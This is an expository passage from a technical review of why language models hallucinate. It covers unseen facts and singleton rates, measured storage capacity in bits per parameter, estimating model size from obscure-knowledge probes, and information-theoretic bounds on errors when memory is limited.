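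Even a corpus approaching the size of the whole web can contain many facts only once. Kalai and Vempala give the example of unremarkable details in ordinary posts and the minutes of public meetings. They add that when frequencies follow a power law, a constant fraction of the items often appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. Collecting more of the same text would then add new facts seen only once about as fast as it repeated old ones.

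### How many examples are enough

The arithmetic is easiest when all facts are equally common and the data contain no mistakes. With $m$ people in the register and $n$ random statements, the chance that a given person never comes up is

$$\left(1-\frac1m\right)^n \approx e^{-n/m}.$$

Coverage, the share of possible questions whose answers appeared in training, is therefore about $1-e^{-n/m}$. Reducing the unseen share to $\epsilon$ takes about $m\ln(1/\epsilon)$ statements. For the register of a million people, about 1.6 million statements leave 20 per cent unseen, 4.6 million leave 1 per cent and 6.9 million leave 0.1 per cent. About 18.4 million are enough to include everybody with 99 per cent confidence, from the formula $m\ln(m/\eta)$ with failure probability $\eta = 0.01$.

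*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* puts the requirement far higher. Its Theorem 4 concerns $m$ independent facts with two possible answers each. According to the theorem, keeping the probability of hallucination at or below $\epsilon$ across all of them, with confidence $1-\eta$, requires a number of examples at least on the order of

$$\frac{m}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{m}{\eta}.$$

For a million facts and $\epsilon = \eta = 0.01$, that comes to 184 billion. A learner that memorises what it reads is a counterexample. After 18.4 million error-free statements about equally common facts, there is a 99 per cent chance that it knows every answer. It then makes no errors, so it meets the target for any $\epsilon$. The constant hidden in "on the order of" can't fix the theorem, because the supposed requirement grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks, while the memoriser's requirement stays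 the same.

The proof starts from a standard result that about $d/\epsilon^2$ examples are sufficient, where $d$ is the VC dimension (the largest number of yes/no labels that a family of classifiers can fit in every combination). It then mistakenly treats this number as necessary. The square does belong when data are unreliable. If each statement about a person were right with probability only $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, it would take on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ statements per person to tell the right answer from the wrong one, just as it takes many tosses to find out which way a slightly biased coin leans. When the statements are always right, only one is needed for each fact. The paper's verbal conclusion, that the data requirement grows with the number of arbitrary facts, is still correct.

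Some real facts are stated far more often than others, which changes both the missing mass and the coverage. Suppose that half of all birthday statements concern 10,000 famous people and the other half concern the remaining 990,000, with equal probability within each group. After a million statements, the missing mass is about 30 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if everyone were equally common, because the famous people are all in the data by then. Coverage is also lower, at 40 per cent compared with 63 per cent. If a test picked people from the register with equal probability, their birthdays would be missing from the data 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as if it picked people in proportion to how often their birthdays are stated in the text.

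Reducing the missing mass to 1 per cent now takes 7.7 million statements instead of 4.6 million, because half of every new batch repeats celebrities' birthdays.

### Changing the singleton rate and the calibration

Miao and Kearns tested the theory in two settings small enough for them to know every true fact. The first used film data from IMDb, with six items in a fixed order: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They drew the number of copies of each fact from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution and sampled 10,000 statements with replacement. They then trained a bigram model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it, on this sample and used it to generate another 10,000 statements. As they raised the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent by changing the shape of the Pareto distribution, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

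The theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration rose too, so the slope of one half is compatible with it. But the experiment is weaker evidence about missing data than the straight line suggests. A bigram model chooses the year from the genre alone, so it can combine two facts from its training data into a false one. In a corpus of fixed size, a low singleton rate generally means fewer distinct facts and so fewer chances to combine them wrongly. Miao and Kearns report that models that use more of the preceding text hallucinate less, which suggests that part of the bigram model's error comes from limited expressiveness.

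For the second setting, they generated 10,000 biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. They fine-tuned four transformer models on samples with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. T5-Small and T5-Large have an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the output, while GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large have only a decoder, like most current chatbots. They measured both "inaccuracy", the share of wrong completions when a prompt asks for a particular person's attribute, and the hallucination rate, the share of false statements when the model writes freely. Both were lower, and training was faster, when the singleton rate was low.

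Miao and Kearns then deliberately disturbed the calibration by giving some training examples extra weight. In the bigram model, they added one count for every pair of neighbouring items in a chosen subset of the data. Doing so for 312 of 5,000 statements halved the hallucination rate in some cases. With all 5,000, the effect disappeared because the proportions stayed the same.

T5-Small was trained normally for two-thirds of the run, on data with a singleton rate of 27.65 per cent, and then 5 per cent of the examples were repeated ten times. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40 per cent. Some settings with greater drawbacks reduced it by 62 per cent. Inaccuracy ended up near its level before the intervention, and the study cites this as evidence that the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy. But inaccuracy kept falling in the comparison run without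 the repetition, so the intervention left the model less accurate than continued normal training did.

The best time to add extra weight differed between the two kinds of model. Extra weight at the start of training lowered the final hallucination rate of the GPT-2 models by 8 to 10 per cent but did not change that of the T5 models. Extra weight at the end, which had helped the T5 models, made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Extra weight at both the start and the end improved none of the four models.

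The GPT-2 result illustrates a limit of the theorem, which allows an uncalibrated model to have a low error rate but doesn't guarantee one. The same disturbance helped one design and harmed another. Miao and Kearns attribute the difference to how the two designs process text, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Their explanation of why the method works is more convincing. Extra weight makes the model overconfident about a small set of true facts, so when it writes freely it states those facts more often and guesses less often. It behaves a little more like the model that copies its training documents. Repetition adds no new facts, so the method can't help someone who asks for the birthday of a person outside the data.

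The same reasoning applies to Miao and Kearns's follow-up proposal to repeat the singletons in particular. This might help a network retain them, but it would also reduce the number of facts that occur once, possibly to zero, without changing the missing mass.

The study also gives a version of the 2024 bound that replaces the miscalibration term, which depends on the unknown source, with a quantity that a developer can compute from the training sample. This version adds an error term. With 200 bins of probability, the term is about 0.027 for 100,000 statements, but 0.085 for the 10,000 used in the experiments. Miao and Kearns therefore treat the inequality as a guide to what to vary and don't try to verify it numerically.

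### Rare facts in real corpora

The first evidence from full-scale models came from studies of the long tail, the many people and things that few texts mention. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* credits Kandpal and colleagues (2023) with finding that GPT-4's factual precision was below 40 per cent for people with fewer than 10 Wikipedia page views a day, compared with over 90 per cent for very popular people. The figures are best treated as rough, because the paper's chart caption puts the boundary at 100 views. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

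Page views track a person's popularity, not the number of training examples that state their birthday, so even exact figures of this kind would not measure missing data. When a model gives the wrong date for an obscure person, the date may have been absent from the training data, the model may have been trained on it without retaining it, or the model may have stored it but failed to recall it when asked.

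Counting the training examples that mention a fact would separate missing data from limited capacity and computational hardness. If missing data were the only problem, accuracy would jump between zero mentions and one, and further mentions would not improve it. If accuracy instead rose gradually from one mention to a hundred, that would point to a different cause, at least if the source text is reliable.

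Counting how often a fact appears requires recognising it in many different wordings, which is one reason Kalai and Vempala expected experiments to be easier in synthetic settings, where each fact has a standard form. The Good-Turing estimate also assumes independent draws, which web text does not provide. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, and if they removed every repetition of every fact, the singleton rate would be 100 per cent even if the corpus left nothing out. Copying lowers the rate. If every web page were copied once, no fact would occur only once, and the estimate of the missing mass would be zero however much the web left out.

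## How many facts a model can store

A model can't store a birthday if its parameters have no room for it, even if the birthday appears many times in the training data. In the register example, Model B needs 8.5 million bits for birthdays but has room for only 2 million. The 2 million figure is an assumption, whereas researchers have to measure the capacity of real models.

The counting argument for Model B applies to any model, so $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each can't hold more than $Pb$ bits of information. Training commonly uses 16-bit parameters, which makes the limit 16 bits per parameter. In most experiments, trained models store far less, between about 2 and 4 bits per parameter.

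### From loss to bits

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used biographies of invented people to measure how much a model can store. A program picked each attribute at random from a fixed list, so the number of bits in an attribute is the base-2 logarithm of the list's length.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date (12 months × 28 days × 200 years) | 67,200 | 16.0 |
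| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Gender | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The biographies also state the city where each person works, but this adds no information because the employer determines the city. The program draws names from 160 million possibilities, so storing which names occur in a set of a million people takes another 7.3 bits per person by Allen-Zhu and Li's formula.

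The model's loss shows how much of this information it holds. For a birthday, the loss falls from 8.5 bits in a model that knows nothing to zero in one that is certain of the right date. A model that has narrowed the birthday down to two dates has a loss of one bit, so it holds the other 7.5. For $N$ people the sum is

$$\text{bits stored} = N\,(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + N\,(\log_2 S_0 - \ell_{\text{value}}),$$

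where $N_0$ is the number of possible names, $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes (so $\log_2 S_0$ is 47.6), and the two $\ell$ terms are the average losses per person, in bits. The losses cover only the words that state the name or the attributes. The rest of each sentence is stock wording, which would blur the measurement.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the parameters must contain at least about this many bits, averaged over randomly generated biographies. The data have to be random because a designer could write the answers for one fixed set of biographies into the program without using any parameters.

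A model can store most of the information about a set of facts and still get many of them wrong. If it has narrowed each birthday down to two dates, for example, it holds 88 per cent of the information but is wrong half the time.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained modernised versions of GPT-2 with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. The training sets contained biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people, and each fact appeared 1,000 times, usually in different wording. Peak storage was between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter, regardless of the network's depth or width. Models learned the biographies almost perfectly when this required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter.

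With only 100 exposures to each fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Longer training would have doubled what these models stored, so they had not reached their capacity. A larger model would also have stored more after the same 100 exposures, so either more training or more parameters could have removed some of the errors.

Lower precision also reduces how much a model can store, but only past a certain point. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of models trained with 16-bit numbers. Rounding to 8 bits had a negligible effect on capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. They used an off-the-shelf package to round the parameters after training, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may also need the lower precision during training.

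With 1,000 exposures, the choice of architecture had little effect on how much a model stored. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as even a mixture-of-experts model, which uses a few of its sub-networks for each piece of text and in this case used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time.

The rest of the training text mattered much more. When Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each mentioned too rarely to learn, the model stored one-twentieth as much of the useful information after 100 exposures. This is one argument for pruning training data. Filler that repeated facts about just 1,000 people many times did no harm. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of two.

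Allen-Zhu and Li infer from the figure of 2 bits per parameter that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The model's capacity of 14 billion bits follows from their measurements, but the comparison is less certain because it depends on their belief that the about 20 billion words in those sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word.

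### Random strings and company records

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training GPT-2-style models, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings of 64 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits of information and each string carried 704 bits. Because the strings have no pattern, a model can only reduce its loss below 11 bits per token by memorising them.

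As Morris and colleagues enlarged the set of strings, the number of bits a model stored rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9 per cent. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. These figures are lower bounds, because training may miss parameter settings that would store more.

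Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured capacity in facts rather than bits. Their main source was a table of real company records, with fields such as founding date and registered capital. Given a company and a field, the model had to produce the exact value. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could reproduce with at least 95 per cent accuracy.

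For a fixed number of passes through the data, capacity rose linearly with the number of non-embedding parameters. These are all the parameters outside the embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million such parameters also predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. Capacity also rose with the number of passes, levelling off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models memorised almost no facts to that standard.

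Lu and colleagues found the same linear pattern for Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts. They estimate that memorising all of it in 100 training passes would take about a trillion non-embedding parameters. The largest model they trained had 308 million, so the estimate extrapolates to a model more than 3,000 times larger.

They also found that models waste capacity on redundant facts. Learning a company's registration number and the reverse, which company has that number, took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Learning two companies' longitudes and the difference between them also took about as much as learning unrelated facts. But closely related fields of one company, such as its type and the code for that type, did share capacity.

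### Why the figures differ

| Material | What counts as stored | Times each item came up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | Any reduction in loss on the facts | 1,000 | 2 bits per parameter |
| Invented biographies | Any reduction in loss on the facts | 100 | 1 bit per parameter |
| Random strings | Any reduction in loss | Tens of thousands, near capacity | 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter |
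| Wikidata | Exact answers, at least 95% right | 100 | About 67 non-embedding parameters per fact |

Repetition probably explains part of the gap between the biographies and the random strings. Morris and colleagues processed about 2 billion strings in each training run. One of their models, with 6.9 million parameters, could store the information in about 36,000 strings, so each string in a set of that size came up more than 50,000 times. When they trained a similar model on 4 million strings, each string came up only about 500 times, and the model stored 18 per cent less than it did with smaller sets. With 8 million strings, each came up about 250 times, and the shortfall was 45 per cent.

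The biographies also require a model to learn how sentences work. When Allen-Zhu and Li used another language model to rewrite the biographies in more natural and varied prose, the trained model stored slightly less factual information. They attributed this to irrelevant details in the rewritten text.

The Wikidata figure is harder to compare because it isn't in bits. If each value were one of 100 million equally likely items, a fact would contain about 27 bits, and the figure would convert to 0.4 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 1 bit per parameter after a similar number of repetitions. All-or-nothing scoring may account for some of the difference, since a model gets no credit for narrowing an answer down to two candidates.

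### A billion parameters' worth of birthdays

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store 2 billion bits. A birthday takes 8.5 bits, so the model can store at most 235 million of them. The limit is 117 million at 1 bit per parameter and 423 million at 3.6 bits.

These figures leave out the bits needed to store whose birthday each one is. Suppose there are 100 possible names for every name in the register. Allen-Zhu and Li's formula then adds 6.6 bits per person, and the number of birthdays the model can store falls from 235 million to about 132 million. The extra bits let the model distinguish names in the register from other names. It could in principle do without most of them if it were only asked about people in the register, but it would then have no basis for deciding when to abstain.

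Storing the birthdays of all 8 billion people alive would take 68 billion bits, or 34 billion parameters at 2 bits each. Some current models are many times larger, so birthdays alone could not fill them. But birthdays have to share the parameters with everything else in the training text, and most people's birthdays appear there far fewer than 100 times.

### Does capacity grow faster than size?

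In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, challenged the linear relationship between parameters and facts. They generated random facts in the form subject, relation, object (as in "Paris, capital of, France") and trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to give the object. For each number of facts $N$, they looked for the smallest width $d$ at which a one-layer model got every fact right. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. The best fit was

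$$d \approx 2.76\,\ln(N + 81) - 10.1.$$

As the number of facts $N$ rose from 45 to 49,920, the width $d$ needed rose only from about 3 to 19. The number of parameters outside the embedding table is roughly proportional to $d^2$, so it grew as the square of $\log N$. At the largest size, 4,617 of these parameters seemed to be enough to store all 49,920 facts, which contain about 700,000 bits. That would be 152 bits per parameter, far more than a 16-bit number can hold.

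The contradiction disappears when the embedding table is counted. Every entity was a token with its own row in the table, so the largest model's table had 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, which made up 99 per cent of the model's parameters. With the table included, that model stored 2.18 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues also do this calculation and find between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets of facts. Each entity was the subject of three facts, so the table grew in proportion to the number of facts. The scaling is better than linear only if the count excludes the table, which was the fastest-growing part of the model.

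Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while shrinking the vocabulary. The model needed a width of 6 with 9,216 entities and one relation, but 45 with 96 entities and 96 relations. The smaller vocabulary shrank the embedding table, so the rest of the network had to store more of the information. Counting all parameters, the model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

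Other proofs show that far fewer parameters are enough. Basareh and colleagues cite one by Kajitsuka and Sato, in which the number needed grows only as $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors. The counting bound still applies, so using so few parameters requires storing each one with extreme precision. For a thousand parameters to store a million yes/no facts, each parameter would have to carry 1,000 bits.

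Basareh and colleagues attribute the linear results of earlier studies to limited tuning and too little training, and their experiments show that both matter. They trained for up to 40,000 passes and used an automated search to tune settings such as the learning rate, its schedule and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, the number of non-embedding parameters needed grew faster than the number of facts. Only the full search produced models that used less capacity for redundant facts, such as symmetric relations. The waste that Lu and colleagues found may therefore come partly from how they trained their models.

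Even with all this tuning, the GPT-2 design stored about as much per parameter as Allen-Zhu and Li had measured. This gives little support to Basareh and colleagues' suggestion that language models may hold substantially more than earlier estimates indicate. A smaller test with a newer design, OLMo-3, supports it more. OLMo-3 memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of about 14. This is roughly 5.3 bits per parameter if OLMo-3 uses the same embedding table for input and output, and 2.7 if it uses two. Both figures are well within the counting bound.

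### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If storage per parameter is roughly constant, the number of obscure facts a model stores should indicate its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) uses this idea to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. The original test, released in April 2026, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many are about when a little-known institution was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on. The revised version drops 89 ambiguous questions and scores each model by its average accuracy across the tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers.

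Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. The line can also be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86 per cent within a factor of three.

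Two of Li's findings fit the storage experiments. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted scores better than the number of parameters in use at any one time. Newer models also scored no higher than older ones of the same size, although they had improved greatly on reasoning tests.

However, the straight line partly results from how the test was designed. Li assigned questions to tiers by checking which of six reference models, in rough order of size, could answer them. Five of the six have known sizes, from 0.5 billion to a trillion parameters, and each is several times larger than the one before. A model one step larger than another can answer roughly one more tier of questions, so scores tend to rise steadily with the logarithm of size. Leaving a reference model out of the fitted line, as Li does, doesn't remove its influence on the tiers.

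The estimates are also sensitive to scoring, since a difference of five points roughly doubles the estimated size. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Li credits *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) with showing that this version's code didn't score answers as the paper described and that its estimates depended on the penalty for wrong answers. Li then removed the penalty, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell by half.

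Refusals also distort the scores. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 per cent of the questions in the fifth tier, while the older model declined 15 per cent. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often decline to answer as lower bounds.

A more basic objection is that a model's knowledge depends on its training data as well as its size. If each answer on the test takes about 9 bits, Li's figure for a founding year, all the answers together take about 12,000 bits, which would fit in 6,000 parameters. A high score therefore implies a large model only if the model also knows the many other facts that are about as obscure. Whether it does depends on what text its developers chose and how often they repeated it.

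Li acknowledges that the method assumes broadly similar training data across models, and the test results show that this data matters. For a subset of 78 questions about entities such as museums and bridges, the share of models that answered correctly correlated at 0.77 with the entity's Wikipedia page views. Models also answered more accurately about the founding years of journals than about those of towns that were equally prominent on Wikipedia. Li attributes this to citations, which repeat a journal's name and dates, while a town's founding date tends to appear only in the history section of its own article. A low score could therefore come from a small model or from a large one whose training text rarely mentioned the facts in the test. Model A, which lacks the data, and Model B, which lacks the capacity, would both score zero on a question about Mia Holdner's birthday.

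## What happens when a model must store too many facts

Model B has room for only 2 million of the register's 8.5 million bits. It could store 235,000 birthdays exactly and drop the others, or keep a blurred record of all one million. The blurred record produces more correct dates, but the model then can't distinguish them from the incorrect ones.

### Blurred facts and missing facts

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove a lower bound on error that separates facts a model saw but stored badly from facts it never saw. There are $N$ questions, each with $K$ possible answers, and chance alone determines which answer is right. A learner sees the answers to $M$ of the questions, keeps $B$ bits of memory, and must then answer a question picked at random from all $N$. If $s = M/N$ is the share of questions it has seen, its error rate satisfies

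$$\text{error} \ge s\,\delta^*(B/M) + (1-s)\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

The second term covers the unseen questions, where the learner can only guess. In the first term, $\delta^*(r)$ is the lowest possible error rate on the seen questions when the learner has $r$ bits for each of them. It comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect copies. Reproducing random answers with an error rate of $D$ takes at least

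$$R(D) = \log_2 K - h(D) - D\log_2(K-1)$$

bits per answer, where $h(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$. A perfect copy takes $\log_2 K$ bits. A copy with errors saves $h(D)$ bits by leaving open which answers are wrong, and another $D\log_2(K-1)$ by leaving open what the right answers to those questions are.

The proof starts from the fact that a memory of $B$ bits can hold at most $B$ bits of information about the $M$ answers. The learner computes its replies from that memory, so they can't contain more information about the answers than the memory does. Replies with an error rate of $D$ contain at least $M \cdot R(D)$ bits, so $R(D)$ is at most $B/M$. The smallest $D$ that satisfies this inequality is the lowest possible error rate on those $M$ answers, and averaging over seen and unseen questions gives the bound.

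Suppose there are 1,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and the learner sees the answers to 500 of them and can store 830 bits. Storing the 500 answers exactly would take 1,661 bits, so the learner has only 1.66 bits per seen fact, half of what it needs. Solving $R(D) = 1.66$ gives an error rate of about 0.26 on the seen facts. The error rate on the unseen facts is 0.9, since the learner can only guess, so the total error is at least $0.5 \times 0.26 + 0.5 \times 0.9$, or about 0.58.

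A learner that stores half of the seen facts exactly and guesses the other half does much worse. It gets 45 per cent of the seen facts wrong and 67.5 per cent of all questions wrong.

An impractical scheme shows how the better result is possible. Before training, someone fills 2<sup>830</sup> tables with random answers to all 1,000 questions. The learner then finds the table that best matches the 500 facts it has seen and stores only that table's number, which takes 830 bits. A typical table gets one answer in ten right, but the best of so many gets about 74 per cent of the seen facts right. That table also answers every unseen question, usually wrongly, and doesn't mark which answers are reliable.

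Wang and colleagues also give a stricter bound for a learner that must record which questions it has seen. In this example, the record alone would take about 995 bits, more than the whole memory. The random tables work without it, so a learner that must always answer doesn't need the record, but one that should abstain on unfamiliar questions needs at least an approximate version.

The same formula gives Model B, which has 2 bits per birthday, an error rate of at least 66 per cent. If it stored 235,000 birthdays exactly and guessed the rest, it would be wrong 76 per cent of the time.

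Seeing more facts does not raise the minimum error across all questions, even when the memory is already full. Wang and colleagues calculate a case with 160 bits of memory and 5,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. As the number of seen facts rises from 50 to 5,000, the minimum error on seen facts rises from 1 to 83 per cent, but the minimum error across all questions falls from 89 to 83 per cent. If more data made a learner worse overall, there would have to be another cause, such as new facts interfering with old ones.

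### Injecting facts into Qwen3 and DeepSeek models

Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in existing language models by training them on invented entities with random names, each paired with a random digit from 0 to 9, so a model that guesses is wrong 90 per cent of the time. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The adapter's rank determines how many parameters it has.

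For Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, the error rates on facts from its training set were as follows.

| Facts in training | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Three other models showed the same rise at rank 16. With 8,192 facts, the error rate was 29 per cent for Qwen3-32B, 43 per cent for a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3, and 33 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its reasoning model R1. The DeepSeek model's error rate on facts it had trained on rose from 3.5 per cent with the fewest facts to 85 per cent with 28,672. That was almost as high as its error rate on entities outside the training set, which stayed at 89 to 90 per cent however many facts it had trained on.

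These results fit the bound, but they are weak evidence that the adapters ran out of memory. Wang and colleagues warn that rank is only a proxy for memory, not a measure of $B$, and that optimisation also affects how much an adapter retains. Based on the published dimensions of Qwen3-8B, the rank-4 adapter had about 3 million parameters. The 8,192 digits contain about 27,000 bits, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per parameter, whereas models trained from scratch can store about 2 bits per parameter. Training was also short, with each fact appearing only 20 times over ten passes through the data. Lu and colleagues found almost no exact memorisation in fewer than about 35 passes. A larger adapter reduced the errors, so they count as a capacity problem if errors are classified by which resource removes them, but longer training might have removed them too.

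The theory also predicts that related facts take less memory. When Wang and colleagues derived 8,192 answers from 820 independent facts, the error rate was 9 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for 8,192 independent answers. But the saving was smaller than the theory implies. The error rate was 56 per cent for 28,672 answers derived from 2,868 independent facts, compared with 8 per cent for 2,048 independent facts.

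### Why a full memory accepts falsehoods

The learners in these experiments had to answer every question. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Anxin Guo and Jingwei Li study a model that may reject a claim. They start with a very large set of plausible claims, of which a small random subset is true. The model trains on all the true claims, keeps a limited number of bits, and then gives any claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true.

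Computer scientists have long studied a yes-or-no version of this task, called membership testing. A standard tool for it is the Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Adding an item sets a few bits to 1, at positions that a fixed scrambling rule computes from the item. The filter accepts an item if the bits at all of its positions are 1, so it never rejects an item that was added, however full the row gets. But as the row fills up, it wrongly accepts more and more items that were never added, because other items have already set all of their bits to 1.

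Guo and Li prove that some such overlap is unavoidable for any method when true claims are very rare among plausible ones. Let $\mu_K(x)$ be the share of true claims that get the score $x$, and $\mu_N(x)$ the share of false claims that get it. The memory needed per fact is then at least

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

bits, and some method comes arbitrarily close to this minimum. If the model accepts every fact and a share $\epsilon$ of the false claims, the sum is $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$. With 5 bits per fact, the model must therefore accept at least one false claim in 32.

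The opposite kind of filter, which forgets some facts but never accepts a falsehood, would need infinite memory under this formula, because the facts it keeps would get a score that no false claim gets. If the set of claims is finite, the filter needs only finite memory, but the amount can be large. It has to distinguish each fact it keeps from all the claims that resemble it, which takes more bits when there are more such claims.

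Birthdays have few enough possible values to make this feasible. Model B could store the birthdays of the first 235,000 people in alphabetical order and answer "I don't know" for everyone after them. It would state no false dates, but it would lose more than three-quarters of the true ones. A model short of memory must therefore either state some falsehoods or leave some questions unanswered, and the training objective determines which it learns to do.

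Guo and Li work out the best choice under log-loss, which penalizes a score of $x$ by $-\ln x$ if the claim is true and by $-\ln(1-x)$ if it is false. The unique best solution gives every fact the same score, gives that score to a share $q$ of the false claims as well, and gives the remaining false claims zero. The memory per fact, which equals $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, determines $q$. If a false claim had a nonzero score that no fact shared, the model could lower that score to zero without using more memory, so the best solution has no such scores. Because the accepted false claims have the same score as the facts, no threshold can remove them without also removing every fact.

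Limited memory makes the model give some falsehoods the same score as facts, but the weights in the training loss determine how high that score is. If true claims as a group count as much as false claims as a group and $q$ is a quarter, the best shared score is 0.8. If every claim counted equally, the best shared score would be close to zero because false claims far outnumber facts, and the model would assign low confidence to both the facts and those falsehoods.

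### Testing the prediction

Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings (the facts) from all other 15-letter strings (the non-facts). The models had about 9,000, 15,000 and 33,000 parameters. Most non-facts got scores near zero, but some scored as high as the facts. In the model with one parameter per fact, the separation between the two sets of scores implied about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for the same losses. The models stored close to 2 bits per parameter.

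These models couldn't have avoided falsehoods as easily as Model B. Singling out each true string from the 26<sup>15</sup> possible strings takes more than 56 bits. With about 2 bits per true string, a model that never accepted a false string could store only 3 or 4 per cent of the true ones.

Giving facts more weight in the loss made the models recognise more of them, but the models also accepted far more falsehoods and stored less information per fact. Guo and Li therefore recommend putting more emphasis on rejecting non-facts. With a low weight on facts, the scores of both facts and non-facts spread out, whereas the theory predicts that they gather at two points. Guo and Li attribute this difference to limits of the architecture.

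They also used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the codes that identify books. In twelve runs, the information in the scores was 14 to 22 per cent above the minimum. Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not measurably improve the trade-off, even for ISBNs, which have some regular structure. The rank-4 adapters stored about 0.17 bits per parameter. This is far below 2 bits, but about 20 times what the rank-4 adapter in the Qwen3-8B experiment would have needed to store its 8,192 digits. The result strengthens the suspicion that training was the problem in the Qwen3-8B experiment.

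In all these experiments, the models learned from labelled examples of false claims and gave scores instead of writing text. Pretraining includes no such labels, so the results show what an efficient memory does when explicitly trained to reject falsehoods, not how often a chatbot invents facts.

### What the closed-world assumption buys

Guo and Li assume a closed world, in which every claim outside the training set counts as false. This means there are no unseen facts, so missing data cannot cause errors. The error floor that Kalai and colleagues derive for calibrated models also disappears, because it depends on unseen facts. A model with enough memory could avoid all errors by accepting everything it had trained on and rejecting everything else, so any errors that remain come from too little memory.

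Some claims outside the training data are true, and a closed-world analysis counts accepting one of them as an error. The limit still applies to models trained to abstain. To answer only when a fact was in its training data, a model must distinguish seen from unseen claims, and this takes the same number of bits whether or not some of the unseen claims are true.

Xu and colleagues make the same assumption and show how many falsehoods a model can avoid by recognising fewer facts. Let $\alpha$ be recall, the share of facts that the model accepts, and $\beta$ the share of false claims that it accepts. If the scores contain at most $b$ bits of information per fact, then in the limit where facts are very rare among plausible claims,

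$$\beta \;\ge\; 2^{-(b + h(\alpha))/\alpha}.$$

With 5 bits per fact and perfect recall, $\beta$ is at least 1/32, as before. If the model raises its threshold until it accepts only half of the facts, the exponent becomes $-(5+1)/0.5 = -12$, and the minimum falls to 1/4,096. A more cautious model can therefore accept far fewer falsehoods, but if there are a million false claims for every true one, it still accepts at least about 244 of them for every fact in the training set.

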